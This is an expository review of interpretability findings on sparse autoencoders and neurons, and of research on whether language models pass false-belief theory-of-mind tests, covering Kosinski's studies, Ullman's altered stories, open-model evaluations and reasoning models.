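Autoencoders that reconstruct the same activations can produce different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same model and text, changing only the random seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more consistent than those that keep the k largest scores. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

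The training text also affects which features the autoencoder separates. If two features always appear together at the same relative strength in that text, a single direction can reconstruct both, so training does not favor separating them.

This doesn't make every finding from an autoencoder unreliable. For example, the plural features affect Pythia's verbs whether or not another autoencoder would have produced the same list of features.

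Autoencoders also often do worse than simpler supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) among the evidence. A researcher who already knows which feature to look for and has labelled examples may therefore do better with an ordinary probe. The comparison is weaker evidence against using autoencoders to find features that nobody has thought to label.

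Arora and colleagues' experiments suggest that researchers may not need to replace neurons as the unit of analysis. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They set all the other neurons to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. Then they set only the selected neurons to their averages and checked whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, passed both tests almost perfectly. Sets of autoencoder features had to be about as large to do equally well.

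Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured the output of the whole feed-forward layer, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. Measuring each neuron immediately after its non-linear function made the sets of neurons about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

Individual neurons sometimes had large effects. The team gave a version of Llama 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron had the automatically generated description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most questions, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

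However, a small set of neurons can control a task even if each one is polysemantic. The agreement experiment used short sentences built from templates and did not test what the same 200 neurons do in other kinds of text. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### What "a neuron for X" can mean

Someone who says that a model has a neuron for French may mean only that one neuron is active on French text and rarely elsewhere. Even this is hard to prove. The French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia also respond to French names in text written in other languages, and ruling out rare exceptions would mean searching billions of tokens. More than half of the activations of another neuron, which had seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, came from section headings.

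The claim may also suggest that the model depends on the neuron. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, setting one French neuron to zero increased the loss on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating a French neuron increased it by only 0.2%. Both models have "a neuron for French" in the first sense, but the larger one barely depends on it. As with the sentiment unit, a neuron can be an excellent indicator of a feature even when much of the same information is available elsewhere in the model.

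A model can also represent a feature without a single neuron for it, as the three neurons for "social security" show. So if researchers found no single neuron that tracks what a character in a story believes, that would be weak evidence that the model does not represent the belief. They would also have to search groups of neurons and directions, and test whether changing them changes the model's answers.

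## False-belief tests and the claim that models have begun to pass them

Readers often have to infer what a story's characters believe from what each has seen and heard, and those beliefs may be false. In the 1980s psychologists developed tests of this ability for young children. In February 2023 a preprint reported that a language model performed about as well on such tests as nine-year-olds.

The ability is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, which is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and knowledge to oneself and others, and to explain and predict behaviour from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe another individual's mental states, and because inferring them helps predict what the individual will do.

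Correctly predicting what someone will do doesn't by itself show theory of mind. Suppose Anna left her keys in a drawer and they are still there. An observer who predicts that she will look in the drawer may have worked out what Anna believes, or may simply know where the keys are. If someone moves the keys without Anna noticing, the two methods give different predictions. Tests of theory of mind therefore often use a character who has a false belief.

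### The two classic tasks

In the moved-object task, also called "unexpected transfer", someone moves an object while a character is away. In a 1983 study, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The best-known version of the task, from 1985, uses two dolls called Sally and Anne.

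Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer devised the mislabelled-container task, or "unexpected contents" task, in 1987. The experimenter shows a child a Smarties tube that turns out to contain a pencil instead of sweets. The child then has to say what somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

Reporting reality gives the wrong answer in both tasks. The child has to distinguish what is true from what the character has reason to believe, and answer based on the character's belief.

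Another shortcut is to assume that the character is always mistaken. Researchers can detect it with a true-belief control, a minimally changed story in which the character's belief is correct. If Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, he should look in the green cupboard.

### The preprint of February 2023

Language models did poorly in early tests. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored at most 60% on a version of the moved-object task, while people score 90% to 100%. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* repeats these figures.

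Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported much better results for newer models in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 20 new stories for each of the two tasks, since the models had probably read the classic ones. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without being able to see inside. The model then had to continue three sentences, each from a fresh start:

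- one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag ("popcorn" is correct)
- one about what she believes is in it ("chocolate")
- one that revealed her belief indirectly, by saying that she is delighted with the bag because she loves eating a certain food ("chocolate").

Every story also had a reversed version, which in this case described a bag of chocolate labelled "popcorn". A task counted as solved only if the model answered all six prompts correctly.

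Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the false-belief tasks. The first version of the largest GPT-3 model, davinci-001, solved about 30%. Davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 70%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of seven-year-olds. Davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 93%, which he compared with that of nine-year-olds.

He also tested whether the words alone could produce the right answers by shuffling the words of one story of each type 10,000 times. davinci-003 got all three answers right in 3% of the shuffled versions of one story and 11% of the other, while choosing at random between the two possible words for each answer would give 12.5%. The model's correct answers therefore depended on word order, so the words alone don't explain them, but many other explanations remain.

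Kosinski hypothesized that an ability like theory of mind had emerged "spontaneously", as a by-product of better language skills. In the terms used earlier, he was mainly claiming that nobody designed the ability and observing that smaller models lacked it. He did not examine the inside of any model.

### Tighter stories and true-belief controls

The preprint drew immediate criticism, including from Tomer Ullman, who showed that davinci-003 failed when he made small changes to the stories. Kosinski revised the tasks and added controls on reviewers' advice. The final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

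The wording of the first set of stories could have made them too easy, as the two versions of one story show. In both, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The first version ended by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was out, which comes close to telling the model that his belief is out of date. The final version omits this sentence. It also drops the prompt that began "John thinks that the cat is in the", leaving "John will look for the cat in the" as the only prompt about his belief. Kosinski had noted in the preprint that mentioning a belief may suggest that it is wrong, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention it.

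The final version has 40 tasks, each with one false-belief story and three controls:

| Version | Cat story | John will look in the | Popcorn story | Sam will report a bag full of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Mark moves the cat while John is out | basket | Sam reads the label "chocolate" | chocolate |
| The character sees the truth | John is there when Mark moves the cat | box | Sam looks inside first | popcorn |
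| Someone tells the character | Mark phones John about the move | box | A cousin phones Sam about the contents | popcorn |
| Nothing misleading happens | Mark puts the cat back in the basket | basket | The label is correct | popcorn |

A model that always reports reality passes every control but fails the first row. A model that always predicts John will look where he left the cat passes the first and last rows of the cat story but fails the two in between. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, which makes eight stories per task. Each story has two prompts, one about reality and one about the character's belief, and a model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task.

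The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo and davinci-003 each solved 20%, davinci-002 solved 5%, and the smaller models solved none. By Kosinski's later account, davinci-003, the model behind the original claim, fell from 90% on the original stories to 60% on the revised ones, and then to 20% when it also had to pass the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% over both changes. This smaller drop is the best argument in the study that GPT-4 was not just assuming that characters are wrong.

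GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks with mislabelled containers and 60% of those with moved objects. Kosinski also fed it stories one sentence at a time. Its prediction for the cat's location switched from the basket to the box when Mark moved the cat, while its prediction for where John would look stayed at the basket. But in the control where Sam had looked inside the bag, GPT-4 wrongly had her report chocolate in 11.5% of 1,000 completions.

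Kosinski describes 75% as the level of six-year-olds, based on a review of 178 studies of children. The comparison is loose because, as he points out, studies of children usually score less strictly. They don't require a child who answers one question about Sally correctly to also pass seven altered versions of the story.

Size alone can't explain the rise in scores. By the estimates Kosinski used, davinci-002 and davinci-003 both have 175 billion parameters, but davinci-002 solved 5% of the tasks and davinci-003 solved 20%.

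The correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks for Kosinski's suggestion that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, produces both scores. Most of the eleven models scored at or near zero on both tasks, and GPT-4 scored far above the rest on both. Almost any two tests that only the newest model can do would correlate strongly in such a sample.

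Kosinski also worded the claim more cautiously in the abstract published in 2024, writing that a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged as an "unintended by-product" of the models' language skills. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied in the same journal with a letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They credited Kosinski with controls that exclude simple rules of thumb, and asked for the kind of tests that animal behaviour researchers routinely run to check further explanations, such as associative learning.

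### What the 16-prompt rule does to the scores

Requiring all 16 answers to be right works like exact-match scoring of a long sum. With independent errors and the same accuracy p on every prompt, a model would solve a share p¹⁶ of the tasks. As an illustration, these are the values of p that Kosinski's figures would imply:

| Model and test | Prompts per task | Tasks solved | Implied accuracy per prompt |
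|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002, with controls | 16 | 5% | 83% |
| davinci-003, with controls | 16 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4, with controls | 16 | 75% | 98% |
| davinci-003, revised stories without controls | 4 | 60% | 88% |

The 55-percentage-point gap between davinci-003 and GPT-4 shrinks to about 8 points when measured per prompt, so part of the apparent jump may come from how performance is scored. The improvement is still substantial, since the implied error rate per prompt falls from roughly 10% to 2%.

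The fall from 60% to 20% is about what one would expect even if davinci-003 found the controls no harder than the original stories. Going from 4 prompts to 16 would by itself reduce 60% to 0.6⁴, or 13%, if errors were independent, slightly below the model's actual 20%. The fall therefore doesn't show that the model had been relying on the assumption that characters are wrong.

Real errors are not independent. A model that misreads one version of the cat story will probably misread others. Adding controls should then lower the score by less than the formula predicts, and the observed fall would be better evidence of the controls' effect. The prompts also differ in difficulty. If davinci-003 and GPT-4 never failed on the eight prompts about reality, for instance, their implied accuracy on the eight about beliefs would be 82% and 96%, respectively. Accuracy on each type of prompt would answer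 the question better than the share of tasks solved.

### Forty-one open models

Kosinski tested only Bloom and OpenAI's models, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's training data. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 41 open models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5), the largest with 32 billion parameters.

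The researchers used 12 moved-object stories that some of them had written for a 2023 study. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. Each story has 16 versions. David either watches Marta move the wine or is out, the last sentence begins either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the text mentions the two places in one of four orders. That makes 192 passages, each of which mentions both places equally often.

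The models did not have to write anything. For each passage the team compared the probabilities of the two places as the next word:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

A positive value counts as the answer "garage", which is correct if David was out and wrong if he watched. The team tested whether the log odds are reliably higher when David was out, which they call sensitivity to what the character knows, and measured how often the answer is right. A model can be sensitive and still often wrong. For example, if a model gives the garage 60% and the fridge 20% when David was out, and 45% and 30% when he watched, the log odds fall from 1.10 to 0.41. Its output depends on what David saw, but it answers "garage" both times.

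Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who had each read a single passage in the earlier study. The 74.5% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 75%, which is the share of tasks it solved when each task required 16 correct answers.

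Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. After controlling for size, the team found no statistically significant effect from the amount of training text or from instruction tuning. If that trend continued, a model ten times as large as the best one should roughly match people. But when the team tested seven larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters, all were sensitive and none scored above 73.4%. Rephrasing the last sentence as a question improved the accuracy of instruction-tuned models by only about 3 points on average and did not raise the best score.

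Performance rises more abruptly with model size in an easier test. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han used passages in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The passages state who saw what, so the model has less to infer than in the story about the wine. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, in some cases because they favoured the colour mentioned last, and three with about 7 billion succeeded regardless of the order of the colours. Qwen was the only family tested at both sizes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both old models by late 2026, made no errors.

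Commercial models have done well on harder tests too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a 2024 comparison with 1,907 people, found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false beliefs but struggled to recognise faux pas. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replaced stories with games in which the player must anticipate an opponent. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in one game and outperformed them in the other, a form of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) start from the observation that models pass false-belief tests and examine only how they do it.

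### Larger models and the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models. Larger models did much better when the character's belief was false, but worse when it was true. Their results for the four sizes of OLMo 2, measured at the end of the main stage of training on text, show how average accuracy hides this decline. The bottom row averages the four figures above it.

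| David's belief | Last sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False | "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True | "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True | "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, as in Trott and colleagues' results. But with some wordings, the answers of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models depended little on what the character had seen. Given "goes to get", the 7-billion model nearly always named the object's real location. The 13-billion model, given "thinks", nearly always named the old location, even when the character had watched the move.

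A fairer measure is how much more often a model names the old location when the character was away than when the character watched. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named the old location 94% of the time when the character was away and 81% when the character watched, a difference of 13 points. With "goes to get", the figures for the 32-billion-parameter model were 83% and 25%, a difference of 58 points. By this measure, the largest model's answers did depend on what the character saw, and more strongly when the sentence did not mention thinking.

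Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to how people use the verb. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "thinks" instead suggests that the speaker is unsure or that Alex is wrong. Training text will therefore often pair "thinks" with mistaken beliefs, and a model can learn this pairing without inferring what Alex has seen. The explanation supports Kosinski's decision to remove that wording from his prompts.

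In Trott and colleagues' analysis, the word "thinks" also made human readers more likely to name the old place, and the size of this effect was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. But what the character had seen affected people's responses considerably more than any model's.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the wording itself changes the answers by steering an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They took the difference between the model's activations on matching "thinks" and "goes to get" passages. Adding this difference to its activations on other "goes to get" passages made the model more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones, as the explanation predicts. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

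Across the 17 models, instruction tuning made the wording matter somewhat less, while training for step-by-step reasoning made it matter more. But the team measured only the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering.

### When the ability appears in training

The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia released copies of their models saved during training, which lets researchers see what a model learns first. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a broad test of grammar within its first 25 billion tokens of training. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the false-belief passages, and even then its scores fluctuated.

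In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), Rivière, Jones and Trott compared the Pythia and OLMo 2 model families on the same 192 passages. The Pythia models were trained on 299 billion tokens each, and the OLMo 2 models on about 4 to 5 trillion. Pythia stayed at chance at every size, up to 12 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters gained almost nothing from its training, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions improved late in training.

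Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both size and a large amount of training text. The evidence for size is stronger, because the OLMo 2 models differ from one another mainly in size. Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in the content of their training text as well as the amount, so the difference in their results may not be due to the amount alone.

Near the end of its main training, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly became more accurate about false beliefs in "goes to get" passages and less accurate about true beliefs in "thinks" passages. In both cases, it was naming the object's old location more often. Together, the changes look more like a growing tendency to treat characters as mistaken than like the new ability that the first change alone would suggest. Later training on instructions and human preferences further improved its answers about false beliefs in "goes to get"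 passages but did not fix its weakness on "thinks" passages.

Rivière and colleagues also asked about plain facts in the stories. They reasoned that anyone who tracks David's belief about the wine should first know where the wine is and who moved it. The results mostly followed that order. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to report where the object started, where it ended up and who moved it before it did well on belief questions, and it usually scored higher on the factual questions.

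The one exception was the question of who had first put the object in place. The model tended to name the second character, who moved it later, even though it predicted the first character's beliefs best. When the sentence said that the second character "thinks" the object is somewhere, the model favoured the old place, although this character can't be mistaken about the new one. It did so more often if the first character had been away, as if it were attributing the first character's ignorance to the second. A reader who followed the story as a sequence of events would not make these mistakes while getting the main question right.

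### Is exposure to language enough?

Kosinski's explanation for his results is that human writing is full of people with different beliefs, so a model that tracks those beliefs will predict text better. To continue "Sam opened the bag, expecting", for example, a model should take into account what Sam had read on the label. He also cites evidence that people with better language skills tend to do better on theory-of-mind tests, and that people who grow up with very little exposure to language develop theory of mind late.

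The modest version of the hypothesis is that exposure to language contributes to theory of mind, and the bold version is that it is sufficient. Language models are useful for testing the bold version because a model trained only on text has no body, family or social life. If such a model dealt reliably with other people's beliefs, language would be enough in principle, although children might still develop theory of mind in another way.

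The open models support the modest version of the claim, because some that were trained only to predict text adjusted their answers to what a character had seen. Simple contamination is unlikely to explain OLMo 2's results, since Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched its training data and did not find the test stories. But the data surely contains other stories of the same type, and the 32-billion-parameter model may have learned their general pattern.

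The evidence for the bold version is much weaker. Trott and colleagues tested whether a model's log odds could account for people's answers so well that knowing what the character had seen no longer helped explain them. If so, the statistics of language, as the model had learned them, would be enough to explain the answers. But knowing what the character had seen still helped for every model. Rivière and colleagues add that their models rose above chance only after training on orders of magnitude more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. They judge language input insufficient to produce a robust ability in the models they studied, but do not extend this conclusion to other models.

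Failures like these can't refute the bold version, since a larger or better-trained model might succeed on text alone. GPT-4's high scores can't confirm it either, because OpenAI has not published the model's training data and trained it on human ratings of its answers as well as ordinary text. Trott and colleagues left such models out for this reason, though they accepted that these models would probably score higher. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, in which researchers would remove all stories in the standard false-belief format from a model's training text and see whether it still learns to pass the test.

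## What changed stories and other failures show

A model trained on many false-belief stories could learn how they usually end without working out what each character knows. Researchers can check for this by changing a detail so that the correct answer is reversed, while leaving the rest of the story familiar. A model that still gives the usual answer has missed the detail or failed to use it.

### Ullman's eight changes

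Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested changed stories on davinci-003, the best model in Kosinski's preprint. In the original popcorn story, the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman then made the bag transparent and added that anyone could see what was inside, so Sam could see the popcorn. The model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

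He made four changes to this story and four to the one about John, Mark and the cat. Each version had a direct prompt about what the character believes or thinks, and an indirect one about what Sam loves eating or where John or Mark will look. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer.

| Change | Direct prompt | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
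| A friend she believes has told Sam about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The model favoured the wrong answer on 15 of the 16 prompts. Ullman originally reported a failure on the remaining prompt too, but later found that an accidental extra space in it had made "chocolate" the most probable answer.

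The question about Mark is the simplest change because it adds no new objects or conversations. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should look there. A model that had only learned that characters in such stories look in the old place would answer that Mark looks in the basket too.

Ullman's argument against theory of mind in the model has three premises:

1. A general ability to reason about beliefs still works after small changes that leave the principles of such reasoning intact.
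2. The model's success did not survive such changes.
3. Revealing failures should count for more than a high average score.

Ullman illustrates the third premise with multiplication. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is still above 99%, but the failure suggests it memorised small products rather than learning a general method. He also thinks researchers should start with a strong presumption against theory of mind in machines, because people readily see minds where there are none.

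The analogy works best when the failed question requires only the ability being tested. Many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. A model that gets the transparent bag question wrong may have failed to work out that people can see through clear plastic, which is a fact about plastic rather than minds. Ullman acknowledged that the failure with the cat on the basket could come from poor understanding of the scene or of spatial relations.

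Eight hand-picked stories also can't show how often a model fails. Ullman accepted that critics could reasonably ask for a systematic test, but he was reluctant to provide one because developers could train models on it. That would raise scores without revealing what the models had learned.

The final version of Kosinski's study gives a partial measure of how often models fail on changed stories, because two of its controls resemble some of Ullman's changes. GPT-4 scored 75% on a test that required passing both controls, so it usually coped with changes of this kind. However, neither control required the model to infer that a character could see through something.

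### Which step fails when the container is transparent

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, built a larger test from Ullman's changes. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. The team wrote up to four changed versions of each of Kosinski's stories, and versions in which the label was correct, for 183 questions in all. Models did worse on the changed stories, and the team concluded that the models relied on shallow rules of thumb.

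The transparent container was especially hard. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right 50% of the time, but the models did worse because they usually followed the label.

Pi and colleagues wanted to know why. To answer correctly, a model has to infer that the character can see through the container, looks at it when she reads the label, and recognises what is inside. The team wrote versions of 14 stories that spelled out these steps and collected 20 answers to each version from each model. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

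| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She then looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She then looks at it and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
| She then looks at it and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

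Explaining transparency did not help. GPT-4 improved a lot only when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. The last two rows test whether the extra words helped by moving the label further from the question, and whether any mention of Anna's mental state would have been enough. Both seem to contribute, but neither accounts for the rise to 90%.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match surface patterns, because the reworded stories were no closer to the classic test than the ones it had failed. They also conclude that its theory of mind was not robust, since inferring what someone learns by looking is arguably part of theory of mind. The second conclusion has better support. Telling GPT-4 that Anna recognises the contents almost tells it what she believes. GPT-4 could use that information despite the misleading label, but rarely inferred it from what Anna could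 see. This may help explain why the same model did well on Kosinski's control in which Sam looks inside the bag.

### People fail some of the changed stories too

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, by Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, was the first study to check whether people find the changes trivial. Of its 1,907 participants, 757 each read one changed story. The GPT models did poorly on these stories, as in the earlier studies, but people also failed half of the changed versions.

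This is a problem for Ullman's first premise because people have a theory of mind. Either some of the changes are not trivial, or having a theory of mind does not guarantee success on them. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether the people and models who failed were following the familiar script or overlooking physical facts such as transparency. Some participants may also have read carelessly. Whatever the reason, a model's failure on a changed story means little without human results on the same wording.

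The main part of the study compared 250 people, about 50 per test, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta. Each model took every test 15 times in separate chats.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | same as people | same as people | same as people |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hints, such as indirect requests | better | no significant difference | worse |
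| Strange stories, including misdirection | better | no significant difference | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | much worse | better |

The human participants and the models all scored almost perfectly on the false-belief test. The team also wrote new items for the four tests that had already been published, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the published ones. Memory of the published items is therefore unlikely to explain its scores.

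The weakest model overall got the best score on the faux pas test, which uses stories where a character unknowingly says something hurtful. In one story, Jill has just bought and put up new curtains when her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but often answered that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

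Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for GPT-4's answer. It might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. It might come up with the right interpretation but be unable to rank it above the others. Or it might recognise the most likely interpretation but avoid committing to it. When they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly, which supports the third reason. They suspect that OpenAI's training against made-up statements made the model overcautious. Its original answer was also defensible, since the story never states what Lisa knew.

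But a model could get a perfect score on the new question by always answering that the speaker probably didn't know. The team therefore wrote six more stories in three versions each. The speaker's remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version, suggested that they did in another, and was neutral in the third. The team gave each item to models and to 900 new participants.

GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction in both cases. In the neutral version, it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, while people did so in 28 of 303. LLaMA2-70B gave similar answers whether the remark was neutral or suggested knowledge. It also reported in every story that someone had said something they should not have said. Its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance, which was always the correct answer there. GPT-4 scored low on the original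 test despite having an ability that showed when the question was reworded.

### Stories built to make a model fail

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, wrote a program that searches for difficult stories. It assembles plots from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. Some characters watch in secret, and others miss an event because they are distracted. After each action, the program updates the state of the world and each character's beliefs, so it can work out the correct answers without a language model.

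The search extends a plot by three actions at a time, questions the target model about the partial story and favours the stories on which it does badly. Each partial story s gets a score:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the model's accuracy on questions about the story. The second term, h(s), is larger if the story seems unlikely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as a given number of characters. The program continues the stories with the lowest total.

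Across 18 types of story, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered between 9% and 77% of questions correctly. It did worst on stories in which characters moved objects between containers and rooms. Llama 3.1 70B's lowest score was 0%, on a different type. On a random sample of 1,000 questions about stories designed to make GPT-4o fail, it got 61% right. It got 68% and 74% right on stories designed to make two other models fail.

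The stories were clear. In a human check of 100 questions, agreement with the program's answers was 99%. But the program was designed to select stories that the model got wrong, so the 9% shows how badly GPT-4o could do, not how often it would fail on ordinary stories.

Many of the failures were on questions that required the model to track events but not beliefs. About half of the questions were of this kind, because the answer would be the same for every character. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' answers would differ. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably follow events, which they would need to do to follow beliefs. A low total score on these stories therefore can't show that a model has a separate problem with beliefs.

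The team used the same program to test what happens when developers train models on such stories, as Ullman had feared they would. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 examples. Its score on ToMi, an older set of moved-object stories, rose from 68% to 95%. Its score on FANToM, which uses long conversations, went from 0.3% to 0.2%. The researchers think the length of the conversations was the obstacle, because their training examples were much shorter. Still, anyone looking only at the ToMi scores would have overestimated what the model had learned.

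### Step-by-step reasoning helps with some changes

The models in these experiments mostly answered without writing out their reasoning first. Doing so could help a model take into account that Sam can't read or that a friend has already told her the truth. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, tested this on six open models from 2023 and 2024. They wrote seven basic stories and up to ten changed versions of each, using five kinds of change from Ullman and five of their own. In a story with one of the new changes, Esther has told her parents that she loves only chocolate truffles. They give her a box of sweets with a card that says she will like them, so she should expect truffles, but the box contains liquorice.

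The models had to state the character's belief after each sentence and then give a final answer. These are some of the average scores for the six models:

| Change | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| Irrelevant details | 67% | 79% |
| Misleading information from a known trickster | 36% | 61% |
| Transparent container | 39% | 44% |
| "On" instead of "in", or a similar change | 33% | 24% |
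| A label the character can't understand | 35% | 27% |
| An object that changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
| A belief based on someone's feelings, as in Esther's story | 38% | 26% |

Reasoning helped most with the trickster and the unchanged stories, but it seemed to make some other changes harder. Nickel and colleagues suggest that a crucial early detail, such as the character being unable to read, loses influence as the model writes more steps. But the evidence that reasoning did harm is weak. Judging by the percentages, each model gave at most 14 answers per kind of change, so a 12-point drop is at most about ten answers across all six models.

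Correct reasoning and correct final answers tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58. The team takes this as a sign that the models mostly based their answers on their reasoning. The correlation could also arise if some stories were easier, so that the models got both the steps and the answer right. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing a step in the written reasoning and checking whether the final answer changes.

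### Models trained to reason

Nickel and colleagues left out models trained specifically to reason, because they could not control the format of the models' reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four such models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Ullman's stories had been public for years, so they wrote new ones based on the same changes. A model got full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half marks for coming close or correcting itself when asked why.

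No model did well on two of the changes to the moved-object story, the one with transparent containers and the one with "on" instead of "in". Averaging the published scores for these two separately from the other five gives:

| Model | Five other changes | Transparent containers and "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
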